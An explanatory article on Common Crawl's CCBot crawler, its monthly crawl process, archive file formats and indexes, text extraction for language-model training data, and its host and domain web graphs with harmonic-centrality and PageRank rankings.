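# Common Crawl's crawler, archive files and web graphs

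## How CCBot carries out a monthly crawl

Common Crawl is a US nonprofit that copies pages from the public web and gives the copies away. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007, and its collection begins in 2008. According to Common Crawl's *About* page, the collection now exceeds 10 petabytes and researchers have cited it in more than 12,000 papers. Its best-known users are the developers of large language models, who filter the text and train on it. According to a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study cited on the same page, at least 64% of the 47 language models it examined, which appeared between 2019 and 2023, were trained on filtered Common Crawl data.

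About once a month, Common Crawl publishes a new release, or crawl archive. Each archive contains captures. A capture is one stored fetch of one URL, the full address of a single page, at one time, so a page fetched in March and again in October has two captures. A host is the full host name in a URL, such as en.wikipedia.org. A registered domain is the name that an owner registers, such as wikipedia.org, and may contain many hosts. Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million hosts in 34.3 million registered domains.

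A website's operator uses robots.txt to specify which crawlers may fetch which paths, and a sitemap to list the site's URLs so that crawlers can find them.

CCBot is Common Crawl's crawler, a program that automatically requests pages from web servers. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the dataset as a sample of the web that generally includes a random subset of a site's pages. Common Crawl has twice changed how it draws that sample.

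### From a custom crawler to Nutch

Ahad Rana wrote the first crawler in-house, and Common Crawl used it from 2008 to 2012. It ran as a series of batch jobs on Hadoop, a system for splitting a large computation across many machines. It used PageRank to help choose pages, scoring each page by how many pages link to it and how high their own scores are. The crawls from those years produced 8.5 billion captures of 6.7 billion different URLs, according to *Common Crawl*, a set of slides by one of the organisation's engineers (Nagel, 2023).

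In 2013 Common Crawl switched to Apache Nutch, an open-source crawler that Mike Cafarella and Doug Cutting had started in 2002. The reason was hardware. As Common Crawl (2014) explained, Rana's crawler suited a data centre full of identical machines with plenty of memory and fast networking. The organisation was moving to rented cloud machines, which came in mixed sizes and could disappear in the middle of a job. (In an old FAQ that is still online, Common Crawl writes that it does not use Nutch. That text describes Rana's crawler, CCBot/1.0, and is obsolete. The current version, CCBot/2.0, runs on Nutch.)

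In its first years on Nutch, Common Crawl rarely had to choose which pages to crawl. The search engine blekko donated rankings and metadata for 140 million websites and 22 billion pages, and CCBot worked through the list. Nagel (2016), in slides for an Apache conference, said this let the team think about how to crawl and leave the question of what to crawl to blekko. The donations ended in early 2015, and without new ones the data became less fresh and its coverage fell. Between 2013 and 2016 CCBot fetched 55 billion pages from only 7.5 billion different URLs, an average of more than seven fetches per URL.

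Occasional donations of up to 400 million URLs continued until 2018, but they did not supply enough URLs to keep the crawler busy. Since 2017, Common Crawl has therefore steered Nutch with its own site rankings, which it computes from the links in earlier crawls using a measure called harmonic centrality.

### The standard Nutch cycle and Common Crawl's variant

Nutch keeps its knowledge of the web in a database, the CrawlDb, which holds every URL it knows along with the fetch status and score of each. An operator starts by loading some seed URLs into it, a step known as injecting. Nutch then repeats a cycle of four jobs:

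1. Generate: select URLs from the CrawlDb and write them to a fetch list.
2. Fetch: download the pages on the list.
3. Parse: extract the text, metadata and links from each page.
4. Update: record the results in the CrawlDb and add the links that the parser found.

Nutch fixes the fetch list before it starts downloading, so it can't follow newly found links until the next cycle. With billions of URLs, just reading and rewriting the CrawlDb is a large job. The delay makes this design poorly suited to news, and since 2016 Common Crawl has run a separate news crawler on StormCrawler, which follows links as they arrive.

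For the main crawl, Common Crawl uses Nutch mostly as an efficient and polite downloader. In the blekko years it turned the donated list into a CrawlDb, generated fetch lists, downloaded the pages and exported them, without parsing the pages or updating the CrawlDb. The version used since 2017 restores part of the cycle. Nutch first updates the CrawlDb with the result for each URL in the preceding crawl, but adds no links. It then flags duplicates, meaning URLs that returned the same content or redirected to the same place. After that, Common Crawl injects new URLs, generates the fetch list, downloads the pages and writes them to WARC files, the standard format for web archives.

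The main crawl does not discover its own pages as it goes, and it cannot add every link it finds. According to Nagel, an average monthly crawl at the time had 3 billion captures, and those pages contained more than 500 billion links to more than 25 billion different URLs. At 3 billion pages a month, fetching each of those URLs once would take over eight months, and new ones would keep arriving in the meantime. Adding every URL from sitemaps is no easier, because a single sitemap index, a file that points to other sitemaps, may cover up to 2.5 billion URLs.

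### Where the new URLs come from

As of early 2023, Common Crawl injected URLs from three sources. One was the links in the preceding crawl, from which it sampled about 4 billion URLs. Another was a sample of 20 million sitemaps, which supplied about 4 billion more. Sitemaps can include pages that no other page links to.

The remaining 1.5 billion came from a short discovery crawl, the part of the process that still closely resembles the textbook Nutch cycle. Common Crawl seeded it with the home pages of 40 million hosts and domains and ran nine cycles in one day, following high-priority links first. Home pages tend to link to a site's newest content, so a shallow crawl picks up recent pages that last month's links would miss.

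The three sources supplied about 9.5 billion URLs, not accounting for overlap, for a fetch list of 4 billion. These URLs went into a CrawlDb that by then held 25 billion URLs in 1.6 TiB of storage, which cost $40 a month. The time and requests needed to visit pages are scarcer than storage, and Common Crawl rations them with a crawl budget for each domain.

The choice of seed URLs can directly change what an archive contains. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* reports that the team added the URLs of llms.txt files (a proposed way for a site to describe itself to language models) for millions of randomly chosen hosts to the seeds for that crawl. CCBot attempted 6.56 million of these URLs, and 69.8% returned 404, the code for a missing page. The archive still contained about 584,000 non-empty files, whereas the two preceding crawls had found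 only some 27,000 hosts with an llms.txt. Someone comparing the archives without knowing about the added seeds could mistake their effect for rapid growth in the format's use.

### From fetch list to captures

The 2023 fetch list of 4 billion URLs covered 60 million hosts in 45 million registered domains. Nutch divided it into 100 segments and worked through them one after another over 14 days. Each segment had 40 partitions, for a total of 4,000, and each partition of about 1 million URLs went to one fetcher task. The crawl ran on 20 machines with two processor cores each, which together had to process about 3,300 URLs a second to finish in two weeks.

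Within a segment, all URLs of one host go into the same partition, and the hosts of one registered domain usually do as well. Nutch then shuffles the partition so that a host's URLs are not grouped together. Because a single task handles all of a host's URLs, it has to look up the host's network address and read its robots.txt only once, and can then keep both in memory. That task also controls how often CCBot contacts the host. If ten tasks held URLs from the same server, each could wait the correct time between requests while the server received ten times the intended load.

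CCBot fetched 3 billion of the 4 billion URLs successfully. Nagel lists the reasons for the other billion without giving their shares:

- The server returned a status other than 200, the code for success. The page may have gone, or moved to another address.
- The site's robots.txt ruled out the path.
- The network connection failed.
- One of the crawler's own machines failed. Common Crawl uses Amazon's "spot" instances, which are cheap but unreliable.
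- The URL dropped off the fetch list before CCBot reached it.

In 2016 Nagel also described a two-hour limit on fetching and a minimum throughput. Limits like these would cut off the end of a long queue at a slow host, and may explain why CCBot never reached some URLs.

CCBot successfully fetched pages from 45 million hosts in 35 million registered domains. It got no pages from the other 15 million hosts on the list, a quarter of the total.

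### Politeness

A crawler that downloads as fast as it can will overload small servers, so well-behaved crawlers identify themselves, follow robots.txt and limit their pace. Nagel writes that this politeness largely determines the crawler's architecture, and the partitioning by host is an example.

CCBot sends its name and a contact link with every request. It does not use residential proxies, which would make its traffic look like ordinary household browsing. Its name is easy to fake, however, and Common Crawl's *CCBot* page warns that other crawlers use it. A site operator can check a suspicious request by looking up its IP address. The address should resolve to a name under crawl.commoncrawl.org, and that name should resolve back to the same address.

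To block CCBot completely, an operator adds two lines to robots.txt, "User-agent: CCBot" and "Disallow: /". If the file does not name CCBot, the rules for all unnamed crawlers apply. Nagel gives the example of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, whose robots.txt completely blocked the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. Its general rules, which covered CCBot, excluded search pages, templates and comment threads but allowed articles. Such rules can improve a crawl by keeping out a good deal of duplicated or personal material. However, CCBot cannot read the links on a page it may not fetch, so it may also miss pages that are linked only from there. CCBot also honours "nofollow", which authors can add to individual links.

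In the 2023 configuration, CCBot waited at least 5 seconds between successive requests to the same host. The current FAQ gives the wait only as a "few seconds". CCBot backs off if a server responds with status 429 (too many requests) or a code in the 500s (a server error). Nagel describes the back-off as exponential, meaning that the delay multiplies with repeated errors. Operators can also set a delay with a Crawl-delay line in robots.txt. The FAQ's example of how to slow CCBot down uses a delay of 2 seconds, which is shorter than the 5-second minimum Nagel gave.

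The 5-second delay limits how many pages one crawl can fetch from a host. Fourteen days contain 1,209,600 seconds, so CCBot can make at most 241,920 requests to a host, and it can reach that number only if every segment includes URLs for that host and the server never returns an error. A Crawl-delay of 10 seconds would halve the maximum. At 5 seconds a page, copying a host with 10 million pages once would take 579 days. Adding machines would not help, because the delay applies per host.

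Few hosts come near the ceiling, since 4 billion URLs across 60 million hosts is an average of 67 each. But the ceiling matters a great deal for the largest sites, and the budget of 150,000 URLs that Common Crawl set in 2022 for hosts in top-ranked domains is below it. The delay applies to each host separately, so a blogging service that gives every blog its own host name can supply far more pages in two weeks than an encyclopedia that keeps millions of articles on one host.

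### Why one archive understates what Common Crawl holds

CCBot fetches only some of the pages it knows about each month. In a July post for Common Crawl (2026), chief technology officer Greg Lindahl explained that the crawler estimates how fast each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that change slowly or never. This frees requests for new pages and pages that change often. Pages not yet due for another visit stay in the CrawlDb in a state called "fetched".

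The number of pages from a site in one archive is therefore a poor measure of how much of the site Common Crawl has. A manual that nobody has edited for years may be missing from this month's archive because CCBot fetched it in an earlier crawl. Lindahl gives the example of Common Crawl's own website, for which the count of "fetched" pages in the CrawlDb is now much larger than the number CCBot downloads in any single crawl. So far, Common Crawl has included this count only in a test version of a dataset called the Host Index. Until a finished dataset includes it, a researcher who wants to know what Common Crawl holds from a site has to collect the distinct URLs from many archives. The result will include pages that the site has since deleted.

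A second, smaller effect comes from CCBot's support for conditional requests, in which a server sends a page only if it has changed. If it has not, the server returns status 304 and no content, and Common Crawl stores that response separately from the successful captures.

Even with this scheduling, most URLs in an archive had been crawled before. The October 2026 archive includes 830.1 million URLs that no earlier crawl had visited, about 38% of its pages. The share was 27% in September, based on the figures in Common Crawl's *September 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

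### The crawler in 2026

Nagel's slides are nearly four years old, but recent release notes give no sign that Common Crawl has changed how it selects pages. The changes listed in Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) concern record identifiers, the indexes and new statistics on network protocols. The August, September and October announcements mention no changes to the crawler. In *March 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, Foppiano, Vaughan and Çelikkanat (2026) report that an upgrade to CCBot's networking library raised the share of fetches over IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, from 0.5% to around 31%. The upgrade affects how CCBot connects to servers but not which pages it selects.

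The October 2026 crawl again took 14 days and was released in 100 segments. It collected 2.16 billion pages, down from 3 billion in the 2023 crawl that Nagel described, but the number of registered domains fell only from 35 million to 34.3 million. CCBot therefore took fewer pages from each registered domain, about 63 on average compared with 86 in 2023.

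## How pages are stored and found: WARC, WAT, WET and the indexes

When CCBot fetches a page successfully, it saves the server's response in a WARC file. Common Crawl then derives two smaller files from each WARC file: a WAT file with metadata and links, and a WET file with plain text. It also publishes two indexes, since the pages of a large site can be spread across thousands of files.

### One page as a WARC record

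Nagel's example is a wiki's home page that CCBot fetched in December 2022. The record has three layers: WARC headers, which the crawler adds; HTTP headers, which a server sends before every page; and the page's HTML.

| Part of the record | In this example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Record type | response | Separates responses from requests and metadata |
| Target URL | wiki.nlpl.eu/Home | The address CCBot asked for |
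| Date | 9 December 2022, 06:54:33 UTC | The time of the capture |
| IP address | 129.240.189.181 | The server that answered |
| Payload digest | SHA-1 checksum starting 3VWAF5JI | A fingerprint of the content, which exposes exact duplicates |
| Length | 21,810 bytes | The size of the HTTP headers and HTML together |
| HTTP headers | Status 200, Apache server, last modified 12 January 2021 | The server's own description of its response |
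| HTML | 21,223 bytes | The page |

A WARC file also contains request and metadata records. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) explains that a request record shows how the crawler asked for the page, and a metadata record holds information about the crawl process. The request can matter because some servers vary their responses based on it. For instance, CCBot asks for English, so a multilingual site may send its English version.

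WARC is the rawest format that Common Crawl publishes, but a record can differ from the bytes the server sent. Many servers compress a page or send it in chunks, and Common Crawl decompresses and reassembles it before storing it. In older captures, the HTTP headers may therefore not match the stored content. In Merity's 2013 example, the headers describe a compressed page of 18,953 bytes, but the record is 73,873 bytes. In the 2022 example, the length is correct and a separate header preserves the original transfer encoding. CCBot does not save a page's images or style sheets, so a capture can't fully reproduce what a visitor would have seen.

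Common Crawl's first archives used ARC, an older format from the Internet Archive. An ARC record starts with a single line of metadata, followed by the response. In *New Crawl Data Available!* (2013), Common Crawl announced that it had switched to WARC, starting with the archive CC-MAIN-2013-20. The new format could store requests, and it could link each text extract to the exact response it came from. (Common Crawl also writes, in *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024), that ARC could not store HTTP response headers. Nagel's slides show a Common Crawl ARC record from February 2012 that has them.)

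The main WARC files contain only responses with status 200. Since autumn 2016, Common Crawl has published robots.txt files and all other responses, such as redirects and missing pages, as two separate sets. Most users of the text can ignore those sets, but anyone studying dead links or changes in crawler rules needs them.

### How large the files are

Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, list these files for an archive of 2.14 billion pages:

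| Type | Files | Compressed size (TiB) |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | 100,000 | 84.78 |
| WAT | 100,000 | 13.92 |
| WET | 100,000 | 5.84 |
| Responses other than status 200 | 100,000 | 2.63 |
| robots.txt | 100,000 | 0.14 |
| CDXJ index | 302 | 0.22 |
| Columnar index | 900 | 0.20 |

An average WARC file is about 890 MiB and holds about 21,400 captures. The matching WET file is about 61 MiB, or roughly 3 KB of compressed text per page. Each of the crawl's 100 segments contains 1,000 WARC files.

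### Why one WARC file can serve as a sample

CCBot divides its work by host, so each fetcher task captures pages from a limited set of hosts. The fetcher job shuffles the captures before it writes the WARC files, so a file isn't limited to one task's hosts. Nagel describes each WARC file as a pseudo-random sample.

This means a small study can use a single file. If 1% of the pages in a crawl are in a certain language, a file of 21,400 captures should have about 214 of them, give or take 15. But a feature that occurs on one page in a million will usually be absent from it.

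The sample isn't perfect, because a file draws on only one segment. The name of the file with the wiki page gives a three-hour window, from 04:39 to 07:39 UTC, in a crawl that lasts about two weeks. Nutch also keeps a certain number of each host's URLs together in one segment. Picking files at random from the whole archive is safer than taking the first few on the list.

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) did this with 224 random WARC files, about 0.25% of those in CC-MAIN-2024-10. The paper cautions that its document counts cover only the sample, not everything Common Crawl fetched from a host. The difference is large for small hosts. A host with 52 pages in an archive, the average in October 2026, would have only about a one in eight chance of appearing in a 0.25% sample.

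### What WAT and WET keep

A WAT file stores its metadata as JSON, a common text format for structured data. For an HTML page, it includes the HTTP headers, the title, other information from the head of the page, and the links with their types and attributes. It leaves out the running text and most of the HTML. The main reason to use a WAT file is its links, from which Common Crawl builds its web graphs. According to a Common Crawl erratum, the title field in all archives from CC-MAIN-2013-20 to CC-MAIN-2024-38 held the last title element anywhere on the page, so if a page had an embedded graphic with its own title, the WAT file could give the graphic's title as the page's.

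A WET record consists of a short header, with the URL and a reference to the original response, followed by the page's text. The conversion strips out the markup, turning headings, links and table cells into plain text. It does not try to identify the main content, so an article comes with the site's menus, header and footer, and little in the text marks where the article starts. In archives from before November 2016, faulty detection of character sets could also garble pages that did not use UTF-8, now the standard encoding.

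Nagel confirmed in *Query task* (Hill, 2022) that Common Crawl uses a Java program to make the WET files. In the 2023 slides, Nagel calls the code behind WAT and WET "legacy" and mentions a long-term plan to replace both with a columnar format. But in 2022 users requested 46 times the volume of WET data that Common Crawl stored, compared with 23 times for WARC and ARC and 10 times for WAT.

### Extracting the text again

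Some well-known training datasets, including C4, RedPajama and Dolma, started from WET files. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) lists several others whose developers extracted the text from the HTML themselves. RefinedWeb and FineWeb use Trafilatura, DCLM uses Resiliparse and Nemotron-CC uses jusText. All three programs try to remove boilerplate, the menus and notices that repeat across a site. jusText, for example, divides a page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, its share of linked text and its share of very common words.

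Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, tested how much this matters. They took English text from WET files and from the three extractors, and applied the same language filter and deduplication to all four versions. They trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from each version, then averaged each model's scores on nine benchmarks of knowledge, language understanding and common sense. AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, ran a similar comparison for Arabic, with a 1.23-billion-parameter model, about 25 billion tokens and ten benchmarks.

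| Source of the text | Gowtham and colleagues, English (%) | AlOtaibi and colleagues, Arabic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WET | 40.57 | 33.39 |
| Resiliparse | 44.02 | 33.60 |
| Trafilatura | 44.29 | 34.03 |
| jusText | 44.74 | not tested |

In English, WET was 3.5 to 4.2 points behind. Gowtham and colleagues report no repeat runs, but that gap is probably too large to be chance. When Li and colleagues trained models of similar size three times each, the scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1 point, though on other benchmarks. By that measure, the differences among the three extractors in the English test could easily be chance.

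The Arabic gap was only 0.64 points at most, perhaps partly because AlOtaibi and colleagues applied a full set of quality filters to every version. These filters discard many of the most cluttered pages, and the English comparison used far lighter filtering. The Arabic test may also not have been sensitive enough to detect much. With Trafilatura's text, leaving out all the quality filters and the deduplication lowered the score by just 0.42 points. The case for avoiding WET is therefore fairly strong for lightly filtered English text, but weak for Arabic on this evidence.

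Average scores don't show how well the extractors handle tables and code. Li and colleagues selected pages with data tables, ran the three extractors on them and mixed each version into the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. On a test of questions about Wikipedia tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's output scored 11.9%, against 3.7% for Trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText, which tends to delete tables. jusText also did worst on code, by up to 3.6 points on a programming test.

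The choice of extractor also affects which pages survive later filtering. Li and colleagues applied DCLM's filters to the output of all three extractors, and only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one extractor. Pooling the pages gave them up to 71% more tokens than DCLM's own recipe, with no loss on general benchmarks, and still up to 58% more after another round of deduplication. Comparing or combining extractors in this way isn't possible with the WET files alone.

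More recently, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to label each block of a page as main content or not. It preserved code blocks better than Trafilatura, scoring 0.91 against 0.13 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Models trained on 62 billion tokens of the resulting text averaged 50.82% on 13 benchmarks, against 49.74% for models trained on text that was extracted with Trafilatura and filtered the same way. To reduce computation, Ma and colleagues group pages built from the same template, run the model on one page per group and turn its decisions into simple rules for the rest. They estimate that only 0.4% of Common Crawl's pages would need the model.

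Even the conventional extractors differ greatly in speed. *FLUX* (2026) reports that Resiliparse took 6.6 hours to process 10,000 WARC files on one rented machine, while Trafilatura took 47.3 hours. At those speeds, the 100,000 files of one monthly archive would take under 3 days with Resiliparse and nearly 20 with Trafilatura. Trafilatura also produced about half as many tokens as Resiliparse. Using WET files avoids this extraction step, and the download is less than a tenth the size of the WARC files.

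### Two indexes, and three uses of one name

Shuffling helps with sampling, but it makes a particular page hard to find. Common Crawl solves this with a CDXJ index and a columnar index. For each capture, both list the WARC file that contains it, the offset where its record starts, and the record's compressed length.

Common Crawl has used the name "URL index" for three different indexes. On 3 June 2026 it renamed the columnar index the "URL Index" (*The Columnar Index Is Now the URL Index*, 2026). The old name described only the file format, and the organisation plans to publish other datasets in columnar form. But older pages use "URL index" for the CDXJ index, and Common Crawl (2013) used it for a third index that is now obsolete. Even the August 2026 announcement lists the CDXJ files as "URL index" and the columnar files as "Columnar URL index". The file lists are a better guide, since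 cc-index.paths.gz belongs to the CDXJ index and cc-index-table.paths.gz to the columnar one.

The CDXJ index is a sorted list with one line per capture. Each line's key begins with the host name in reverse, so commoncrawl.org/get-started becomes org,commoncrawl)/get-started. Sorting by this key groups together the pages of each domain and the domains under each country code. In the mailing-list thread *Overloading index.commoncrawl.org and bulk index downloads*, Nagel showed that all the .fr entries of one monthly index were in four files, while the .com entries took up 155 files, more than half of the index.

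Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* explains that the files consist of compressed blocks of 3,000 lines. A much smaller summary file lists the key at which each block starts. To find a URL, a program searches the summary and then decompresses only the block that should contain the key. The August 2026 archive needs over 700,000 blocks for its successful captures, but a binary search can find the right one in about 20 steps because each step halves the list.

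This works well for someone who already has a URL, but it is much less useful for finding, say, every page in Malayalam. Although the CDXJ lines include the detected language, they are sorted by URL, so a program would have to read the whole index.

The columnar index suits that task. Common Crawl builds it from the CDXJ index and stores it as tables in Parquet, a format that keeps the values of each column together, so a database query in SQL has to read only the columns it uses. Nagel's query for Malayalam pages in CC-MAIN-2022-49 found 509,602 captures across 3,243 registered domains under .com, and another 111,051 under .in, India's top-level domain. Queries by language work only for archives from CC-MAIN-2018-39 onwards, when Common Crawl began to record languages.

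Reading the whole table for one month, about 300 GB, cost around $1.50 on Amazon's Athena query service in September 2025, according to Common Crawl's *URL Index*. Most queries cost far less. One that counted pages per domain under .mt, Malta's top-level domain, read about 240 KB. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, tallied languages, domains and file types across all 2.19 billion rows for *The April 2026 web, by the numbers*, which took a few minutes and cost a few cents.

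Common Crawl also runs a public server for CDXJ look-ups, with strict rate limits. Common Crawl (2026) recommends the columnar index for anything heavier than interactive use. The CDXJ index has a separate set of files for each crawl, so tracing a page through the years takes one look-up per crawl.

### Fetching a single capture

The wiki page from the start of this section shows how an index entry leads to a page:

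1. Look up the URL in the index for CC-MAIN-2022-49. The entry gives a WARC file, an offset of 56,202,708 and a length of 7,445.
2. Request only bytes 56,202,708 to 56,210,152 of that file. The last byte is the offset plus the length minus one, since the range includes both ends.
3. Decompress the 7,445 bytes with gzip. The result is the complete record, with the WARC headers, HTTP headers and HTML.

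The method depends on Common Crawl compressing every record separately. If it compressed each WARC file as a single stream, a reader would have to download and decompress the first 56 MB to reach this page. Separate compression also makes it easy to build a small collection. Someone who has fetched all the Malayalam records can join the compressed records end to end to make a valid WARC file.

Command-line tools could always make these requests, but browsers stopped scripts on other websites from reading the responses until Common Crawl changed its server settings in May 2026. A simple web page can now query either index and display an old capture without a server of its own.

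### Where to get the files

Amazon hosts the main copy of the archives on S3, its cloud storage service, through a sponsorship programme for open data. Each release includes lists of file paths. Adding one prefix to a path gives the file's S3 location, and adding another gives its HTTPS address.

HTTPS is convenient for single records or a few files. For a whole archive, it makes more sense to rent machines in Amazon's Northern Virginia region, where the data is stored, because downloading the August 2026 WARC files over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than eight days. Common Crawl also offers cc-downloader, which fetches files without overloading its servers, and warc2zip, which converts WARC files into zip files that people can open with ordinary software.

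In May 2026 Common Crawl began experimenting with a second copy of its archives on Hugging Face, starting with the April archive, CC-MAIN-2026-17, and keeping the same folder layout as S3. *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available in a Hugging Face Storage Bucket* (2026) says the copy includes both indexes and all the main file types, and should be faster for machines near some data centres outside Amazon's Virginia region. According to the documentation for Daft, a data-processing library, Hugging Face has crawls from 2026 onwards. Older archives are still available from S3.

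## How the web graphs are built and used to rank sites

Common Crawl ranks sites using the links in its own captures, and uses these rankings to guide CCBot. Jobs on Spark, a system for processing data across many machines, extract the links and turn them into a graph, a network of nodes joined by edges.

### From links to graphs

In the host graph, each node is a host. An edge from one host to another means that CCBot found at least one link in that direction, so a thousand links count the same as one. The links include those that load images, fonts and JavaScript libraries, according to Common Crawl's graph statistics page. A host that serves fonts to millions of sites can therefore rank very high even if it has no pages worth reading.

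Each release merges the links from three successive crawls. Nagel noted in reply to Baranawal (2021), in *Time aware web-graphs*, that the merged graph does not mark which crawl a node or edge came from. A link removed after the first crawl therefore looks the same as a current one.

Common Crawl then builds a domain graph from the host graph by merging all hosts of one registered domain into a single node. To find the registered domain, it uses the public suffix list, a catalogue of the endings under which people can register names, such as .com and .co.uk. Because .co.uk is on the list, the registered domain of news.bbc.co.uk is bbc.co.uk, not co.uk. If en.wikipedia.org and de.wikipedia.org both link to www.un.org, the host graph has two edges and the domain graph has one, from wikipedia.org to un.org.

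The newest release is Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs August, September, and October 2026* (2026). Its host graph has 242.8 million nodes and 2.4 billion edges, but 178.6 million of the nodes (73.55%) are "dangling", meaning they have no outgoing edges. Some dangling hosts returned only error pages or link to no other host. Others are hosts that CCBot never crawled, which are in the graph only because crawled pages link to them. The largest group of hosts that can all reach one another by links has 38.6 million members.

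The size of the graph varies a great deal, as Common Crawl's announcements show:

| Crawls merged | Hosts (millions) | Edges between hosts (billions) | Registered domains (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | 481.6 | 3.4 | 209.5 |
| June–August 2025 | 691.1 | 5.0 | 207.6 |
| August–October 2025 | 468.4 | 8.0 | 97.7 |
| September–November 2025 | 235.7 | 9.5 | 100.7 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 279.4 | 13.4 | 122.3 |
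| March–May 2026 | 262.4 | 8.1 | 118.8 |
| June–August 2026 | 235.0 | 3.1 | 119.7 |

Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, the host graph lost two-thirds of its nodes and more than a third of its edges. The entire fall in nodes was in dangling hosts, which have no outgoing links. CCBot may never have visited many of them, so the fall doesn't show that the web shrank. Subtracting the 632.4 million dangling hosts from the summer 2025 graph leaves 58.7 million hosts with outgoing links. The same subtraction for Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) gives 62.4 million.

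Common Crawl gives no reason for the fall in these release notes. One clue is the jump of 210 million hosts just before it, when the June–August graph replaced the May–July one. The number of registered domains fell slightly at the same time, so existing domains must have gained a huge number of subdomains. This happens when a spam network generates host names automatically, though there could be other causes. Changes in the number of edges are just as hard to explain. It nearly doubled while the number of hosts was falling, and has since dropped by more than 80% from its peak, although the monthly archives stayed at around 2 billion pages. Anyone using the graphs to measure growth would have to account for these swings first.

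The October 2026 graph keeps a leading "www." in host names, which earlier graphs stripped, so example.com and www.example.com can now be two nodes. This change can only raise the number of hosts, so it does not help explain the fall.

### Harmonic centrality and PageRank

Common Crawl ranks every node by harmonic centrality and publishes PageRank alongside it. The harmonic centrality of a node x is

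H(x) = Σ 1/d(y,x), summed over all nodes y other than x,

where d(y,x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A node that links directly to x adds 1, a node two links away adds 1/2, and a node that cannot reach x adds nothing.

Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) describes the score as how reachable a node is from all the others, so the distance has to follow links towards the node being scored. If it followed links outward, a site could raise its own score just by linking to popular sites. Common Crawl's statistics page writes the distance as d(v,u), where v is the node being scored, which could suggest the outward direction. For the theory, Common Crawl refers readers to Boldi and Vigna's *Axioms for Centrality*. Because the score depends on incoming links, dangling hosts can receive a score but cannot add to another host's. This is useful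 to a crawler because it can rank a host that it has never visited.

PageRank models a surfer who most often follows a random link from the current page but sometimes jumps to a random page. The probability of following a link is the damping factor, usually set to 0.85. Each node divides the score it passes on equally among the nodes it links to.

The two measures can disagree, as in a five-node graph where A, B and E each link to C, and C links to D.

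- Harmonic centrality: three nodes are one link away from C, so H(C) = 3. D has C at distance 1 and the other three at distance 2, so H(D) = 1 + 3 × 1/2 = 2.5.
- PageRank: nothing links to A, B or E, so all three have the same minimum score, s. C scores s + 0.85 × 3s = 3.55s. C's only link goes to D, which scores s + 0.85 × 3.55s = 4.02s.

Harmonic centrality puts C first because more nodes are close to it. PageRank puts D first because D receives everything that C has to pass on. (The PageRank formula on Common Crawl's statistics page leaves out damping. Applied literally to this graph, it would give all five nodes a score of zero.)

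Harmonic centrality and PageRank also rank real sites differently. Nagel lists the 26 highest-ranked .edu domains by harmonic centrality, and all of them rank lower by PageRank. Stanford ranks 78th by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank, and Brigham Young University ranks 394th and 2,736th, respectively.

Computing harmonic centrality exactly would require a separate search of the graph for each of 242.8 million hosts. Common Crawl uses an approximation called HyperBall, which gives each node a small counter that estimates how many different nodes it has taken in:

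1. Each node's counter starts with only the node itself.
2. In each round, every node merges into its counter the counters of the nodes that link to it. After t rounds, the counter estimates how many nodes can reach it in at most t links.
3. The increase in round t is the number of nodes at distance t. HyperBall multiplies it by 1/t and adds the result to the node's score.
4. The process stops when the counters stop growing.

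In the example, D's counter goes from 1 to 2 to 5. The increases are 1 and 3, so the score is 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, as before. Merging does not count a node twice, even if it can reach D by several routes.

The software, the WebGraph framework from the University of Milan, has to hold the whole graph in memory, so it compresses the graph heavily. The October 2026 host graph takes 4.8 GiB, or about 17 bits per edge. Nagel wrote in reply to Bertasi (2025), in *Page Rank in 2025*, that a laptop with 32 GiB of memory can process a domain graph of about 100 million nodes.

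### How well the ranking resists spam

A spammer can create many sites that link to one another to make them look important. Common Crawl says harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate this way than PageRank, and Nagel's slides also describe it as more robust, though the formulas only partly support this.

Suppose a spammer sets up 1,000 hosts that all link to one target. Each host adds 1 to the target's harmonic centrality, for a total of 1,000. The target's PageRank becomes 851 times that of a host with no incoming links. If the target links back to all 1,000 hosts, its PageRank rises to about 3,067 times that minimum, because score passes back and forth between the target and the hosts. Its harmonic centrality stays at 1,000.

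It also makes a small link farm count for much less than one link from the well-connected part of the web. In the October 2026 host graph, a link from any member of the largest connected group makes a host reachable from all 38.6 million members. If each member were five links away, they would add 7.7 million to the host's score. A farm of 1,000 spam hosts would add a negligible amount by comparison, and 500,000 would add about 6% as much.

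But harmonic centrality has a weakness, because it does not divide a node's influence among its links as PageRank does. If the host that scored 7.7 million linked to a million spam hosts, each would be six links from the 38.6 million and would gain about 6.4 million. A spammer therefore needs only one good link, and could perhaps get it by buying an expired domain that other sites still link to.

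Common Crawl sets crawl budgets from the domain graph, in which all the subdomains of a domain form one node. This gives some protection against spam, because a spammer gains no more in that graph from a million subdomains than from one, and has to register new domains to add nodes.

Ranking alone did not keep spam out. In October 2017 the crawler found a spam cluster and captured 56 million pages from 70,000 of its domains, 1.5% of that crawl. Those pages linked to 320,000 domains and 2.5 billion subdomains. Nagel accepts that some spam belongs in a sample of the web, and the main problem was the extra work of looking up an address and requesting robots.txt for every new subdomain.

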